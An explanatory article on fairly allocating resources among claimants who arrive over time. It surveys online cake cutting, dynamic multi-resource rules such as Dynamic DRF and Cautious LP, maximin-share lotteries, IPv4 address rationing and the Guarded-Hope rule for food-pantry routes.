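# Fair allocation of resources by AI among a population that keeps changing

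## What changes when claimants arrive and leave

Fair division is the study of how to split something scarce among people who each have some claim to it. Its mathematical study began in the 1940s with Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in Poland. Most of the classic results assume that everyone with a claim is present before the division starts, but in practice some claimants often arrive later. A food bank loads its van before it knows how many people will be waiting at the last stop. A data centre allocates memory to the jobs running now, and more jobs will come in an hour. A country that drains an aquifer leaves less water for people who have not been born. In each case, some of what the allocator gives out today may be owed to people who arrive later.

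A claimant is any person, firm or program entitled to be considered for a share, and the allocator is whoever or whatever decides the shares. An AI allocator is often a fixed optimisation rule that engineers wrote in advance, as in Borg, the software Google uses to assign computing jobs to machines. It may instead be a learned policy, which estimates from past outcomes who benefits from what. *Keep Everyone Happy* (2024) studies an example, a platform that has to match each arriving user with a service provider while it is still learning which pairs work well. It may also be a language model that reads a description of the claimants and writes a decision. Impossibility results apply to all three, because the obstacle is information that no allocator has. A positive guarantee covers only an allocator that actually carries out the rule for which the guarantee was proved.

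### Dividing among a fixed group

Suppose N people share B litres of water, and each wants as much as they can get. If each person gets B/N, nobody would rather have another person's share, so the division is envy-free. No water is left over, so nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less, which makes the division Pareto efficient. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) observes that equal division is the only allocation with both properties in this case.

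People with different tastes can do better than equal division. For example, Ana and Ben are sharing two divisible goods, rice and beans. Ana values all the rice at 1 and all the beans at 2, while Ben values the rice at 2 and the beans at 1. These numbers come from an example in *Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019). The usual way to find a good allocation is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everybody's utilities.

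| Allocation | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each good to each person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Beans and a tenth of the rice to Ana, the rest to Ben | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.78 |
| Beans to Ana, rice to Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last row has the highest product of any possible split. Ana would value Ben's rice at only 1, so she does not envy him, and Ben does not envy her either. The split is also efficient, because each good goes entirely to the person who values it more. Maximising the product also has an advantage over maximising the sum. If Ana had stated all her values on a scale ten times larger, every product in the table would grow tenfold and the same row would still have the highest, but an allocator maximising the sum would give her everything.

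Maximizing the product of people's utilities leads to envy-freeness because it gives the same result as a market in which everyone has an equal budget. If Ana and Ben have one token each and each good costs one token, Ana buys the beans, Ben buys the rice, and nothing remains unsold. Neither envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's purchase and did not want it. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, trace this equivalence to work by Eisenberg and Gale in 1959. It holds whenever doubling a person's bundle doubles its value to them. For other utilities with diminishing returns, maximizing the product guarantees only that each person values their own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's.

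Goods that cannot be divided are harder to allocate fairly, because if two people want one house, somebody will be envious. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual fallback, envy-freeness up to one good. Under this standard, one person may envy another's bundle as long as removing some single item from that bundle would end the envy. Maximising Nash welfare achieves this when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) proves that no other rule that ranks allocations by utilities alone does so, even if "one good" is loosened to any fixed number of goods.

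The Nash rule also works fairly well when the group changes, provided the allocator can start again. According to *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017), the rule is population-monotonic for a divisible cake with additive values. This means that if the allocator divides the cake again after someone joins, nobody already there gains, and if it does so after someone leaves, nobody who stays loses. But dividing again requires taking back what people already hold, which is often impossible because they have used it up.

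### Claimants who come one at a time

Walsh (2011), in *Online cake cutting*, starts with the example of an office birthday. Colleagues arrive at different times and some have to leave early, so the host cannot wait for everyone before cutting the cake. In the formal model, the cake is the interval from 0 to 1. Each claimant values the whole cake at 1 but can distribute that value over it in any way, so one claimant may value only the icing. Claimants arrive in a fixed order. At each step, the procedure takes account of who is present, how many are still to come and how much cake is left. It then either waits or gives a piece to someone present, who leaves with it. At least one person must leave with their piece before the last claimant arrives, since otherwise the problem would be ordinary cake division.

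No procedure of this kind can guarantee each of n claimants a piece they value at 1/n of the cake or more, because the last to arrive may want only the piece that the first took away. Weaker tests are therefore needed. An earlier version of *Online Cake Cutting* (Walsh, 2010) proposed forward envy-freeness, which requires that no claimant prefer a piece given to someone else after that claimant arrived. (The 2011 version calls this property "weakly envy free".) The idea is that people are not entitled to envy cake that was gone before they arrived. A companion test, forward proportionality, requires that each claimant get a fair fraction of the cake that remained when they arrived.

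One procedure gives the entire cake to the first person who arrives. Later arrivals get nothing, but they don't envy anyone who arrives after them, because those people get nothing either. They also get a fair fraction of the remaining cake, since none remains. The procedure is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their tastes, because the procedure ignores tastes. It is also efficient, at least if the first arrival likes every part of the cake, since any other division would take something from that person. Walsh uses this example to prove that a procedure can pass all these tests, and adds at once that it is not very fair.

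Walsh's online version of cut-and-choose is a more sensible procedure, but it does worse on the same tests. The person waiting cuts a slice, and the next arrival either takes it and leaves or declines it, in which case the cutter takes it and leaves. Suppose three people arrive. The first values only the right half of the cake, the second only the right two thirds, and the third only the left three quarters, each evenly within that range. The first person cuts off the left two thirds, which they value at exactly a third of the cake. The second person values that slice at half the cake and takes it. The first then cuts the piece from 2/3 to 5/6, the third person accepts it, and the first keeps the rest.

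Each person received a fair share of the cake that was left when they arrived. But the third person's slice is worth only a ninth of the whole cake to them, because most of the part they liked had already been taken. The procedure gives all three something, but it is not forward envy-free in general. In Walsh's four-person example, the first claimant leaves with a slice they value at a quarter of the cake, and the last gets a slice the first would have valued at two thirds.

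An allocator can satisfy forward envy-freeness by giving everything away before later claimants arrive. Walsh recognized this and posed the open problem of finding natural conditions that sensible procedures meet but this one fails. Any test meant to protect future claimants will have to count what the allocator gave out before they arrived.

According to *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026), most research on "online fair division" assumes that goods arrive over time while the people receiving them stay the same. For example, a food bank might receive donations through the day and share them among the same charities. The problem is different when claimants come and go, because someone who has left can't be given a later share to make up for a missed one, as a charity can.

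### Fairness, efficiency and disruption

The effect of an arrival or departure depends largely on whether the good can be reused. Food, vaccine doses, donated kidneys and telescope hours are used up, while computer memory, housing and office space can pass from one holder to the next. When a good can be reassigned, a departure frees a share for somebody else, and the allocator can in principle shrink the shares of present holders to make room for a newcomer. Such cuts are disruptive. For example, a job running in reclaimed memory has to stop or move.

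*Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (Vardi, Psomas and Friedman, 2022) describes how three goals conflict when a cloud platform shares memory among users who come and go. The goals are to divide the memory fairly, leave none of it idle, and avoid disrupting anyone. Any two are easy to meet if the platform gives up the third.

Suppose the platform has 120 gigabytes of memory. If disruption does not matter, it can divide the memory equally again at every arrival, giving 120 gigabytes to a lone user, then 60 each to two, then 40 each to three. This uses all the memory and keeps the shares equal, but when the sixtieth user arrives, the platform must cut 59 people's shares, which brings the total to 1,770 cuts. If fairness does not matter, the first user can have all 120 gigabytes until they leave, and then the next user can. Vardi and colleagues quote Microsoft engineers who said that users disliked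 this and most often asked that one person's large job not take over the whole cluster. If idle memory does not matter, everyone can have the same share, so small that the platform never needs to cut it.

An allocator cannot achieve all three together. If the whole resource is already allocated and the allocator may not reduce any share, the next person to arrive gets nothing. Real systems compromise. Borg, for example, lets operators cap the number of tasks that an update may disrupt, and skips any change that would exceed the cap.

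The allocator has fewer options with goods that are consumed. It cannot take back a meal that somebody has eaten, however much disruption it allows, so it can only trade fairness to later arrivals against waste, meaning leftover resources that some claimant could have used.

### How much the allocator knows about who is coming

Aleksandrov and Walsh distinguish allocators that have information about the future from those that have none. A finer division into four cases is useful when the population changes.

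The allocator may know how many people will come but not what they will want. This doesn't matter for a single uniform good, since each of the n claimants can receive an equal share. It is a serious problem when there are many different items that cannot be divided. The standard measure of fairness in that case is the maximin share, which is the value a claimant could secure by sorting all the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Kulkarni, Mehta and Shahkar (2025), in *Online Fair Division*, use a two-person example to show how little the first person can safely be given. Suppose there are 100 items. The first person likes them all equally, so their maximin share is 50 items, but a cautious allocator gives them only ten. If the second person wants only two particular items and both were among those ten, nothing they value is left. Any first bundle of two or more items carries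 this risk, so the allocator can safely give the first person only one item, or 2 percent of their maximin share.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the allocator knows something about claimants' tastes. If each arrival is one of k types with known preferences, Kulkarni and colleagues show that the allocator can guarantee everyone 1/k of their maximin share, whatever the order of arrival. If types are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, then under mild conditions everyone gets nearly half of their maximin share with high probability. An allocator that knows nothing about tastes can choose at random which items to give away, so that no particular item is likely to go early. *Single-or-Sample* (Chawla, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to give the first guarantee for claimants whose tastes are unknown, provided those tastes don't depend on the allocator's random choices.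 With probability at least 0.4, every claimant gets at least 1/24 of their maximin share. This is a weak guarantee for uses such as disaster relief, and there is a limit to how much it can be improved. Even when each claimant simply wants or does not want each item, no method can give everyone their full maximin share with probability above 0.8.

A different allocator knows only a probability distribution over the number of people. Sinclair and colleagues use the example of a mobile food pantry in New York State. Its operators have records of earlier visits but learn the turnout at each site only when they arrive. The right share is still B/N, but N is unknown until the last stop. Suppose the van carries 600 kilograms and past turnout has ranged from 200 to 300 people. Giving each person 2 kilograms leaves enough for 300 people, but 200 kilograms will be left over if only 200 come. If the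 operators give each person 3 kilograms and 300 people come, the last 100 will get nothing.

If an allocator has no forecast and may not cut anyone's share of a divisible good, it can use a rule from Vardi and colleagues that needs only an upper limit n on the number of people. The first arrival gets 1/H of the resource, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The shares add up to the whole resource if all n people come, and at every moment each person holds at least 1/H of what an equal division among those who have arrived would give. With a limit of 100 people, H is about 5.19, so each person is guaranteed about 19 percent of an equal share. But if only three people come, about 65 percent of the resource goes unused, and if all 100 come, the first holds 100 times as much as the last. Without a limit on numbers the guarantee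 disappears, because H grows without bound as n increases and the guaranteed fraction shrinks towards zero.

All these models assume that the allocator doesn't affect who arrives. The order is fixed, or chance or an adversary decides who comes next. That assumption fails when the allocation itself affects who comes to exist. Housing, child benefits and the water supply of a new town all influence how many children people have, and when. A generous scheme that merely attracts more applicants is different, because those applicants would have existed anyway, better or worse off somewhere else. Suppose that 12 units of a good can support either three people with 4 units each or four people with 3 units each, and that the plan chosen determines how many people will live. Both plans are envy-free, and neither wastes anything. These definitions compare shares within one population, so they can't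 rank the two plans. The choice depends on whether the fourth person, who exists under only one plan, has a claim that the other plan would fail to meet.

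## Hold back an equal share for everyone expected

An allocator that knows how many people will come can divide the stock by that number from the start. With 100 litres of water and four people expected, the first to arrive gets 25 litres and the other 75 stay in the tank. The equal share is a fraction of the whole stock, so this rule, unlike Walsh's forward proportionality, prevents the first arrival from getting everything.

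The moral case for this rule is that people usually aren't to blame for arriving late. A family at the last stop on a food van's route has done nothing to deserve less than a family at the first. In the strongest version of this view, nobody's guaranteed minimum should depend on when they arrive.

John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue for the premise behind this view, that being first or having waited longest does not in itself give anyone a stronger claim to a scarce good. The closest thing they find to a theory of such a claim is John Locke's account of property, in which a person can take unowned land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody can meet that condition with a scarce good, because whatever one person takes, someone else goes without. John and Millum also imagine a government that promises to decide by the end of the week how to distribute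 a limited supply of a flu drug. Frightened people start queuing on Monday, but John and Millum doubt that the queue obliges the government to give them any priority.

They do accept that arrival order can be a fair way to choose. If people are similarly placed and each is equally likely to come first, a queue gives them the same chances as a lottery. This weakens the strongest form of the view when the order is a matter of luck. It doesn't apply to the food van, because the last village on the route is last every week.

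### Why full use leads to envy

Holding back equal shares gets harder with several resources, because people who need different things can often each get more than 1/n of what they need. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) introduced the standard model. One of its examples is a computing cluster shared by university faculty. The allocator knows the number n of people with access. They arrive one at a time, state their needs on arrival and never leave. The allocator can add to a person's share later but cannot reduce it, because the person has either committed the resources to a long project or used them up.

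Each claimant runs many copies of one task, so they need resources in fixed proportions. Extra processors are useless to them without matching memory. Kash and colleagues write these needs as fractions of the cluster's total, scaled so that each claimant's largest is 1. Someone with demands of 1 for processors and 1/9 for memory uses 1 percent of the memory for every 9 percent of the processors. Processors are this person's main, or "dominant", resource, and their share of it measures how much work they can do.

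Kash and colleagues want a rule with four properties. Everyone should be able to do at least as much work as they could with 1/n of every resource. Nobody should ever prefer another person's share to their own. Nobody should gain by misstating their needs. The fourth property is a form of efficiency they call dynamic Pareto optimality, which allows for saving some resources for later arrivals. When k people are present, they are jointly entitled to k/n of each resource, and no other way of dividing that entitlement should make one of them better off without making another worse off. If everyone needs some of every resource and nobody holds more than they can use, this means that the k people present use at least k/n of at least one resource.

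Kash and colleagues prove that no rule can be both envy-free and dynamically Pareto optimal once there are at least three claimants and two resources. Suppose the allocator expects three people. The first has demands (1, 1/9) and the second (1/9, 1), so the first mainly needs processors and the second mainly needs memory. Once both are present, dynamic Pareto optimality requires them to use at least 2/3 of one resource. But if each held less than 3/5 of their main resource, they would use less than 3/5 + (1/9 × 3/5) = 2/3 of the processors, and likewise of the memory. One of them must therefore hold at least 3/5 of their main resource. Say it is the first. If the third person arrives with the same needs as the first, at most 2/5 of the processors remain, and the third person envies the first.

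The same argument works for larger groups. One of the first two people must hold at least 9/(5n) of their main resource. With 100 people expected, that is 1.8 percent, and if the other 98 all have the same needs as that person, they can average only about 1 percent each. The late arrivals can still have their equal share, but no part of the surplus that existed because the first two needed different things. People who accept that everyone is entitled to 1/n can still disagree about who is entitled to that surplus.

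### Two ways to handle the surplus

An allocator could drop one of the two conflicting properties. When each person arrives, Equal Split gives them as much of a 1/n share as they can use, and it never adds to that. Nobody envies anyone, but much of the cluster may sit idle. Dynamic Dictatorship also gives each arrival an equal share, then gives all the surplus to whoever came first. Each rule keeps the other three properties, but Kash and colleagues find neither compelling and propose two rules that weaken a property instead of dropping it.

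Their first rule, Dynamic DRF, weakens envy-freeness. DRF stands for dominant resource fairness, an earlier rule for fixed groups. Each arrival releases another 1/n of every resource into a common pool. The allocator then raises the share of whoever holds the least of their main resource, raising tied shares together, until the pool runs out of some resource.

Kash and colleagues give an example with three resources and three people, whose demands are (1, 1/2, 3/4), (1/2, 1, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/2, 1).

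1. The first person arrives and gets 1/3 of their main resource.
2. The second person arrives, and the pool grows to 2/3 of each resource. The allocator raises both people to 4/9 of their main resources. This uses 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of the first resource, and it exhausts the other two at the same moment.
3. The third person arrives and can get only 1/3 of the third resource, because the others hold the remaining 2/3. The first two stay at 4/9.

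The third person has a smaller share than the others but doesn't envy them, because each of their bundles also contains only 1/3 of the resource the third person needs most. If the third person had the same demands as the first, they would still get 1/3 but would envy the first person's 4/9.

Dynamic DRF satisfies what Kash and colleagues call dynamic envy-freeness, which allows one person to envy another only if the other arrived earlier and has received nothing since the envious person came. They reason that some envy of earlier arrivals is unavoidable if the cluster is to be well used, but that it would be unfair to keep adding to a share that somebody present already envies. Their standard is stricter than Walsh's forward envy-freeness, which Dynamic Dictatorship satisfies even though the first person's share keeps growing while others envy it. On its own, dynamic envy-freeness would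 still let an allocator give everything to the first arrival, which the guarantee of an equal share rules out.

The other rule, Cautious LP, keeps full envy-freeness but weakens efficiency. (LP stands for linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.) At each step the allocator gives out as much as it can while making sure it can still avoid all envy later, whatever the people still to come need. There are infinitely many possible future demands, but Kash and colleagues prove that the allocator only has to consider futures in which everyone still to come is a copy of one person already present. To stop a newcomer envying someone, the allocator never has to give the newcomer more of any resource than that person already holds. The worst case for the supply of processors is therefore a newcomer who is a copy of the person holding the most processors.

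When the third person turns out to be a copy of the first, the rules give these results for the two people who caused the conflict.

| Rule | Shares of main resource held by the first two | Processors in use before the third arrives | Third person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Split | 33% and 33% | 37% | 33% |
| Dynamic Dictatorship | 63% and 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Dynamic DRF | 60% and 60% | 67% | 33% |
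| Cautious LP | 47% and 47% | 53% | 47% |

Under Cautious LP, everyone ends with 9/19 of their main resource. But before the third person arrives, 47 percent of the processors are idle, compared with 33 percent under Dynamic DRF.

Which rule is fairer depends on whether arriving early should count for anything. Kash and colleagues start from the intuition that earlier arrivals should have some priority, and Dynamic DRF fits that intuition. If John and Millum are right that being first gives no claim in itself, the first two people's extra share needs another justification, such as the work they can do with resources that would otherwise sit unused. That justification is strong if the third person arrives in a year but weak if they arrive in an hour, because the first two keep the extra share permanently.

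Neither rule rewards lying, as long as everyone needs at least a little of every resource. Real jobs often don't need some resources at all, and then lying can help. Kash and colleagues give an example of Dynamic Dictatorship with four people and three resources, in which the first person exaggerates their need for the third resource. That person gets less when the second person arrives but finishes with 5/8 of their main resource instead of 1/2. Dynamic DRF can also be manipulated when demands can be zero. Kash and colleagues could not establish whether any rule would then combine the equal-share guarantee, dynamic Pareto optimality and strategyproofness.

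They tested their two rules on a seven-hour record of workloads from a Google computing cluster, in which each task used memory and one or more processor cores. In each simulation, they drew the demands of n tasks at random and added the tasks one by one. After each arrival, they recorded the sum of all tasks' shares of their main resources and the smallest of those shares. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulations and compared both figures with what an allocator could have achieved if it had known all the later demands in advance.

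With 20 claimants and with 100, the two rules produced almost the same sum, but they treated the worst-off person differently. Dynamic DRF gave that person more than Cautious LP did while few people had arrived, but less towards the end. Cautious LP's smallest share kept rising, and by the last arrival it was close to the best possible. This is good evidence that a cautious allocator can end up doing nearly as well without knowing people's needs, at least for workloads like these. The simulations didn't test what happens when the allocator is wrong about n, because everyone it expected arrived.

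### Items that cannot be divided

When the goods are items that can't be divided, the equal share becomes the maximin share, which is the worst of the n bundles a person makes when splitting the items as equally as possible. The randomized method of Chawla and colleagues gives everyone at least 1/24 of that share with probability at least 0.423.

The idea is easiest to see when every item is worth less than 1/12 of each person's maximin share. Suppose 100 people are coming. Each person, on arriving, ranks the remaining items from most to least valued and divides the list into groups of 300, three times the number of people. The person then gets one item, drawn at random, from each full group. Each item has at most a 1 in 300 chance of going to any given person, so it has at least a two-thirds chance of remaining when the last person arrives.

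The ranking protects the person choosing, because an item drawn from one group is worth at least as much to them as any item in the next group down. Their draws together are therefore worth at least 1/300 of everything that remains, minus a small loss on the top group. All the items together are worth at least 100 times the person's maximin share. If half of that value remains when they arrive, they get at least 50/300 = 1/6 of their maximin share, minus a loss of at most 1/12, which leaves at least 1/12. Chawla and colleagues prove that with n people, the chance of anyone getting less than this is at most n times e<sup>−n/10</sup>. For 100 people, that is under half a percent. For 20 people, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

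A simpler lottery would be to toss a separate coin for each item, but then the number of items each person gets would vary too much. In a large group, somebody would almost certainly get nothing.

Valuable items need separate treatment, because someone who wants only 100 of the items would otherwise have at most about a one in three chance of drawing any of them. So in the full method, anyone who sees an item worth at least 1/24 of their maximin share takes their favourite item and leaves, and the allocator counts one person fewer when it sets the size of later groups. These early exits make the guarantee much weaker, because a long run of them can leave the last few people at risk of getting too little.

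The rule is weakest for late arrivals, the people it is meant to protect. In the proof, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 37 percent for the last person to arrive, 13 percent for the one before and 5 percent for the one before that, and it is close to zero for early arrivals. The true risks may be lower, but they do depend on arrival order.

Chawla and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to choose a few people at random and give them nothing. With 1,000 claimants, leaving out 14 is enough to give all the others 1/24 of their maximin share with at least 99.9 percent probability. Each person then has about a 1.5 percent chance of getting nothing, whenever they arrive. The other remedy is to plan for 1,014 people when 1,000 are coming. Everyone is then guaranteed a fraction of a slightly smaller share, the worst of 1,014 bundles, and nobody is left out. This seems better wherever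 a slightly smaller share is still useful.

There is also a limit on what any method can achieve. Suppose there are 200 items and 100 people. The first person likes all the items equally, so their maximin share is two items. The other 99 all want only the same 100 items, so the maximin share of each is one item. The allocator doesn't know which 100 they are. If it gives the first person two items and both are among those 100, only 98 are left for 99 people. The chance of this is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 25 percent, however the allocator chooses. Chawla and colleagues extend this argument to show that no method can give everyone a fraction c of their maximin share with a probability of 1 − c²/5 or more in every case. For c = 1/24 this limit is above 0.999, which is far higher than 0.423.

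Li, Wang and Wu (2026) fill part of that gap in *Randomized Algorithm for MMS Allocation of Chores with Online Agent Arrivals*. They guarantee everyone a fraction x of their maximin share with probability at least 1 − 85x², for any x up to 1/15. For example, everyone gets at least 1/15 of their maximin share with probability at least 0.62, or at least 1/24 with probability at least 0.85. This result applies when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, whereas the method of Chawla and colleagues also covers people for whom extra items are worth less and less. Li and colleagues get stronger results for chores, such as tasks shared among volunteers who arrive one by one. As the group grows, the chance that anyone's burden is much more than twice their maximin share approaches zero.

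All these guarantees assume that claimants' tastes and order of arrival are fixed before the allocator makes its random draws. Computer scientists call this an oblivious adversary. Randomness doesn't help against an adaptive adversary, which sees the draws before deciding what the next person wants. In the two-person example from Kulkarni and colleagues, if the first person's ten items are drawn at random from the 100, a second person whose tastes were fixed in advance has less than a 1 percent chance of losing both of the items they want. But an adaptive adversary can make the second person want two of the ten items already taken. With enough items, it can break any guarantee this way, however small.

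The weaker opponent is realistic for disaster relief, because a family's needs do not depend on the outcome of somebody else's lottery. It is less realistic for a firm that wants whatever its rival has just received. An allocator dealing with such a firm needs some advance knowledge of tastes. With k known types, the method of Kulkarni and colleagues guarantees 1/k of the maximin share, and they prove that no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/√k. Berlin, Eden and Feldman (2026) report in *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice* that Zhou has since shown the best guarantee without randomness shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With 100 types, 1/k is a hundredth and 1/√k is a tenth.

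### When the number is wrong

Every rule in this section requires knowing n, the number of people who may come. That is reasonable for the university cluster, because Kash and colleagues assume that the members contributed equally to it. Unlike a relief centre, the cluster has a record of contributions, which gives n and shows why each member deserves an equal share.

Overestimating how many people will arrive wastes resources. If the third researcher in the table never comes, the reserve stays idle permanently, which is 33 percent of all the processors under Dynamic DRF and 47 percent under Cautious LP. *Dynamic Fair Division of Multiple Resources*, the slides of an earlier talk (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2013), lists low initial use of resources as the drawback of Cautious LP. An allocator that could take shares back could lend out the reserve in the meantime, but the model forbids taking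 shares back. An underestimate is worse for the people it affects. If a fourth researcher arrives after the three in the table, they get no processors because both rules have already given them all out.

Permanent departures cause less trouble, because the allocator can divide what those people held the same way it divides a new arrival's entitlement. Kash and colleagues report that the impossibility results become "daunting" if people can leave and come back, or if their needs can change.

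The internet's address system shows what happens when an allocator holds back equal shares without knowing how many recipients to expect. RIPE NCC distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. According to its *What is IPv4 Run Out?*, in September 2012, when it was down to its last large block of addresses in the old IPv4 format, it began limiting each member to one block of 1,024 addresses. The last large block contained about 16.8 million addresses, so the limit amounted to planning for roughly 16,000 newcomers.

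The reserve lasted until November 2019, and RIPE NCC credits it with supplying many thousands of new networks. Members that came later could only join a waiting list for addresses that others had given back, and each would get 256, a quarter of the earlier share. So the rule protected latecomers for seven years, after which the size of a newcomer's share again depended on when it arrived.

The number of claimants also depended on the rule itself, because a company could open several member accounts and collect a block for each. RIPE NCC's *IPv4 Waiting List Implementation* (2019), the proposal to cut the block to 256 addresses, argued that smaller blocks would make the supply last longer and discourage extra accounts, since each would bring fewer addresses for the same fee. It also recorded the objection that if the reserve lasted longer, newcomers might put off moving to IPv6, the newer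 format meant to end the shortage, because they could still get old addresses. The proposal's supporters replied that new networks needed a few old addresses to use IPv6 at all.

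## Ration by forecast and choose how much to waste

An allocator with only a forecast of how many people will come can't work out an equal share until the last of them has arrived. Suppose a van carries 132 kilograms of food to two villages, with ten people waiting at the first and either one or two at the second. An equal share is 12 kilograms if one person is at the second village and 11 if two are. If the driver gives the first ten people 12 kilograms each and then finds two more, those two get only 6 each. If the driver gives the first ten 11 each and then finds one more, 22 kilograms remain. The driver can give that person all 22, twice what anyone else got, or give them 11 and waste the rest. Sinclair and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no rule can guarantee avoiding both envy and waste when the size of a later crowd is at all uncertain.

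Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the allocator should choose openly how much envy to accept, then waste as little as that choice allows. The usual alternative is to pick a single objective, such as making the smallest share as large as possible, and let a computer optimise it. They call this approach fundamentally flawed because the choice of objective already settles the trade-off between envy and waste, and the allocator never sees the other options.

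### Three measures of error

In the simplest version of the model, a truck carries B units of food to T sites in a fixed order. At each site the operators count the people waiting, decide how much each person will get, and drive on without coming back. The model is based on the mobile pantry run by the Food Bank of the Southern Tier in New York State. The food bank serves 70 sites and may wait two or three weeks between large deliveries.

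Hindsight envy is the most that anyone would gain by swapping their share for somebody else's. Counterfactual envy is the largest gap between what anyone got and what they would have got if the operators had known every number in advance. Waste, the third measure, is the stock left at the end.

The van carrying 600 kilograms of food for between 200 and 300 people shows why the allocator needs all three measures. If the operators give each person 2 kilograms and only 200 people come, hindsight envy is zero because everyone gets the same share. But each person could have had 3 kilograms, so counterfactual envy is 1 kilogram and waste is 200 kilograms. Hindsight envy would also be zero if the operators gave nobody anything.

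Sinclair and colleagues prove that counterfactual envy is never more than hindsight envy plus the waste per person. In the example, the 1 kilogram of counterfactual envy equals the 200 wasted kilograms divided among 200 people. So an allocator that keeps shares nearly equal and wastes little must give each person close to the fair share.

### Why less envy means more waste

The smallest counterfactual envy that any rule can achieve is of order 1/√T, because the first site has to be served before anyone knows the total turnout. In 2019 the pantry's largest site, in the town of Avoca, drew an average of 314.6 people per visit, with a standard deviation of 57.3, or 18 percent. Over 100 independent visits like that, high and low turnouts partly cancel out, and the expected total is 31,460 people with a standard deviation of 573, or 1.8 percent. Over 10,000 visits, the standard deviation would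 be 0.18 percent of the expected total. The fair share is the stock divided by the total turnout, so it is uncertain by about the same percentage. Whatever the operators give at the first site, there is a reasonable chance that the fair share will turn out to be higher or lower by roughly that much.

Some waste is also unavoidable if envy must stay below a limit L. The waste is at least of order √T or 1/L, whichever is smaller. When m sites remain, their crowds may exceed the forecast by about √m people, so the operators need about √m spare shares to avoid running short, measuring food in average shares and ignoring constants. If the crowds are no larger than forecast, the operators can use up the spare food only by giving people more. The envy limit lets them add at most about L per person, or Lm in total, so at least √m − Lm is left over.

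This quantity is largest when m is 1/(4L²), where it equals 1/(4L), so halving the permitted envy doubles the unavoidable waste. Once L falls below about 1/√T, the route is too short for m to reach that value, and the unavoidable waste levels off at about √T. These are limits on what a rule can guarantee, so a lucky day may still end with an empty truck. Sinclair and colleagues prove that, on long routes, waste of this order occurs with probability at least about one in twelve.

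### How Guarded-Hope works

Sinclair and colleagues designed a rule, Guarded-Hope, that matches these limits up to constant and logarithmic factors. It uses only two share sizes, which they call guardrails.

1. Before setting out, the operators estimate the largest total crowd they could plausibly face. They divide the stock by that number to get the lower share.
2. They choose how much envy to accept and add it to the lower share to get the upper share.
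3. At each site, they check whether they could give everyone present the upper share and still have enough to give the lower share to everyone they might plausibly meet later. If so, they give the upper share.
4. Otherwise, they give the lower share. If they can't afford even that, they divide whatever remains equally among the people present.

Suppose a truck carries 1,100 kilograms to ten sites, each with 100 people expected, and the operators are confident that no more than 1,100 people will come in total, so the lower share is 1 kilogram. The operators accept envy of 0.2 kilograms, so the upper share is 1.2. The safety margin of 100 people shrinks with the square root of the number of sites left, to 95 people when nine remain and 89 when eight remain.

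| Site | People present | Stock on arrival (kg) | Stock needed for the upper share here and the lower share later (kg) | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,100 | 120 + 995 = 1,115 | 1 kg |
| 2 | 85 | 1,000 | 102 + 889 = 991 | 1.2 kg |
| 3 | 100 | 898 | 120 + 784 = 904 | 1 kg |

The small crowd at the second site leaves enough food to give everyone there the upper share, but not enough to do the same at the third. If exactly 100 people then come to each of the other seven sites, five of the ten sites get the upper share and 18 kilograms are left over. A fixed share of 1 kilogram would have left 115 kilograms. In hindsight, the fair share would have been about 1.12 kilograms, so nobody's share is more than 0.12 kilograms away from it.

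Waste stays low because the safety margin shrinks as the truck nears the end of its route. Sinclair and colleagues show that, with high probability, the last site to get only the lower share is within about 1/L² sites of the end. At that point the spare stock only has to cover the uncertainty about the remaining sites, which is about 1/L.

On a route of T = 1,000 sites with envy of order T<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 0.1 of an average share, those are the last 100 sites, and the waste is about √100 = 10 shares. The table compares this with giving everyone the same cautious share, again leaving out constants.

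| Rule | Hindsight envy | Counterfactual envy | Waste (shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, about 0.03 below the forecast average | 0 | 0.03 | 32 |
| Fixed share, about 0.1 below the forecast average | 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Guarded-Hope with an envy limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Sinclair and colleagues compare the last two rows, which allow the same counterfactual envy, and Guarded-Hope wastes a tenth as much as the fixed share in the middle row. But an operator who wanted a fixed share would have no reason to choose the middle row, since the top row has less counterfactual envy and less waste. Compared with the top row, Guarded-Hope cuts waste by about two thirds but gives some people visibly more than others.

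The trade-off between envy and waste is much less severe when new stock keeps arriving and the allocator can store what it doesn't use. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) studies random deliveries to a store of limited size. Strict fairness is again very inefficient, but the inefficiency falls exponentially as the permitted envy and the size of the store increase. With a single truckload, doubling the permitted envy only halves the waste.

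### Tests on pantry data

Sinclair and colleagues tested the rule on simulated routes based on the food bank's 2019 records. The sites included Avoca and Cayuga Meadows, a housing complex for older people in Ithaca, where the average crowd was 25.9 people with a standard deviation of 3.3. For each run, they picked sites at random and drew each crowd's size from a normal distribution with that site's mean and standard deviation. They stocked one unit for each person expected and averaged the results over 200 runs. Their most detailed comparison used routes of 100 sites.

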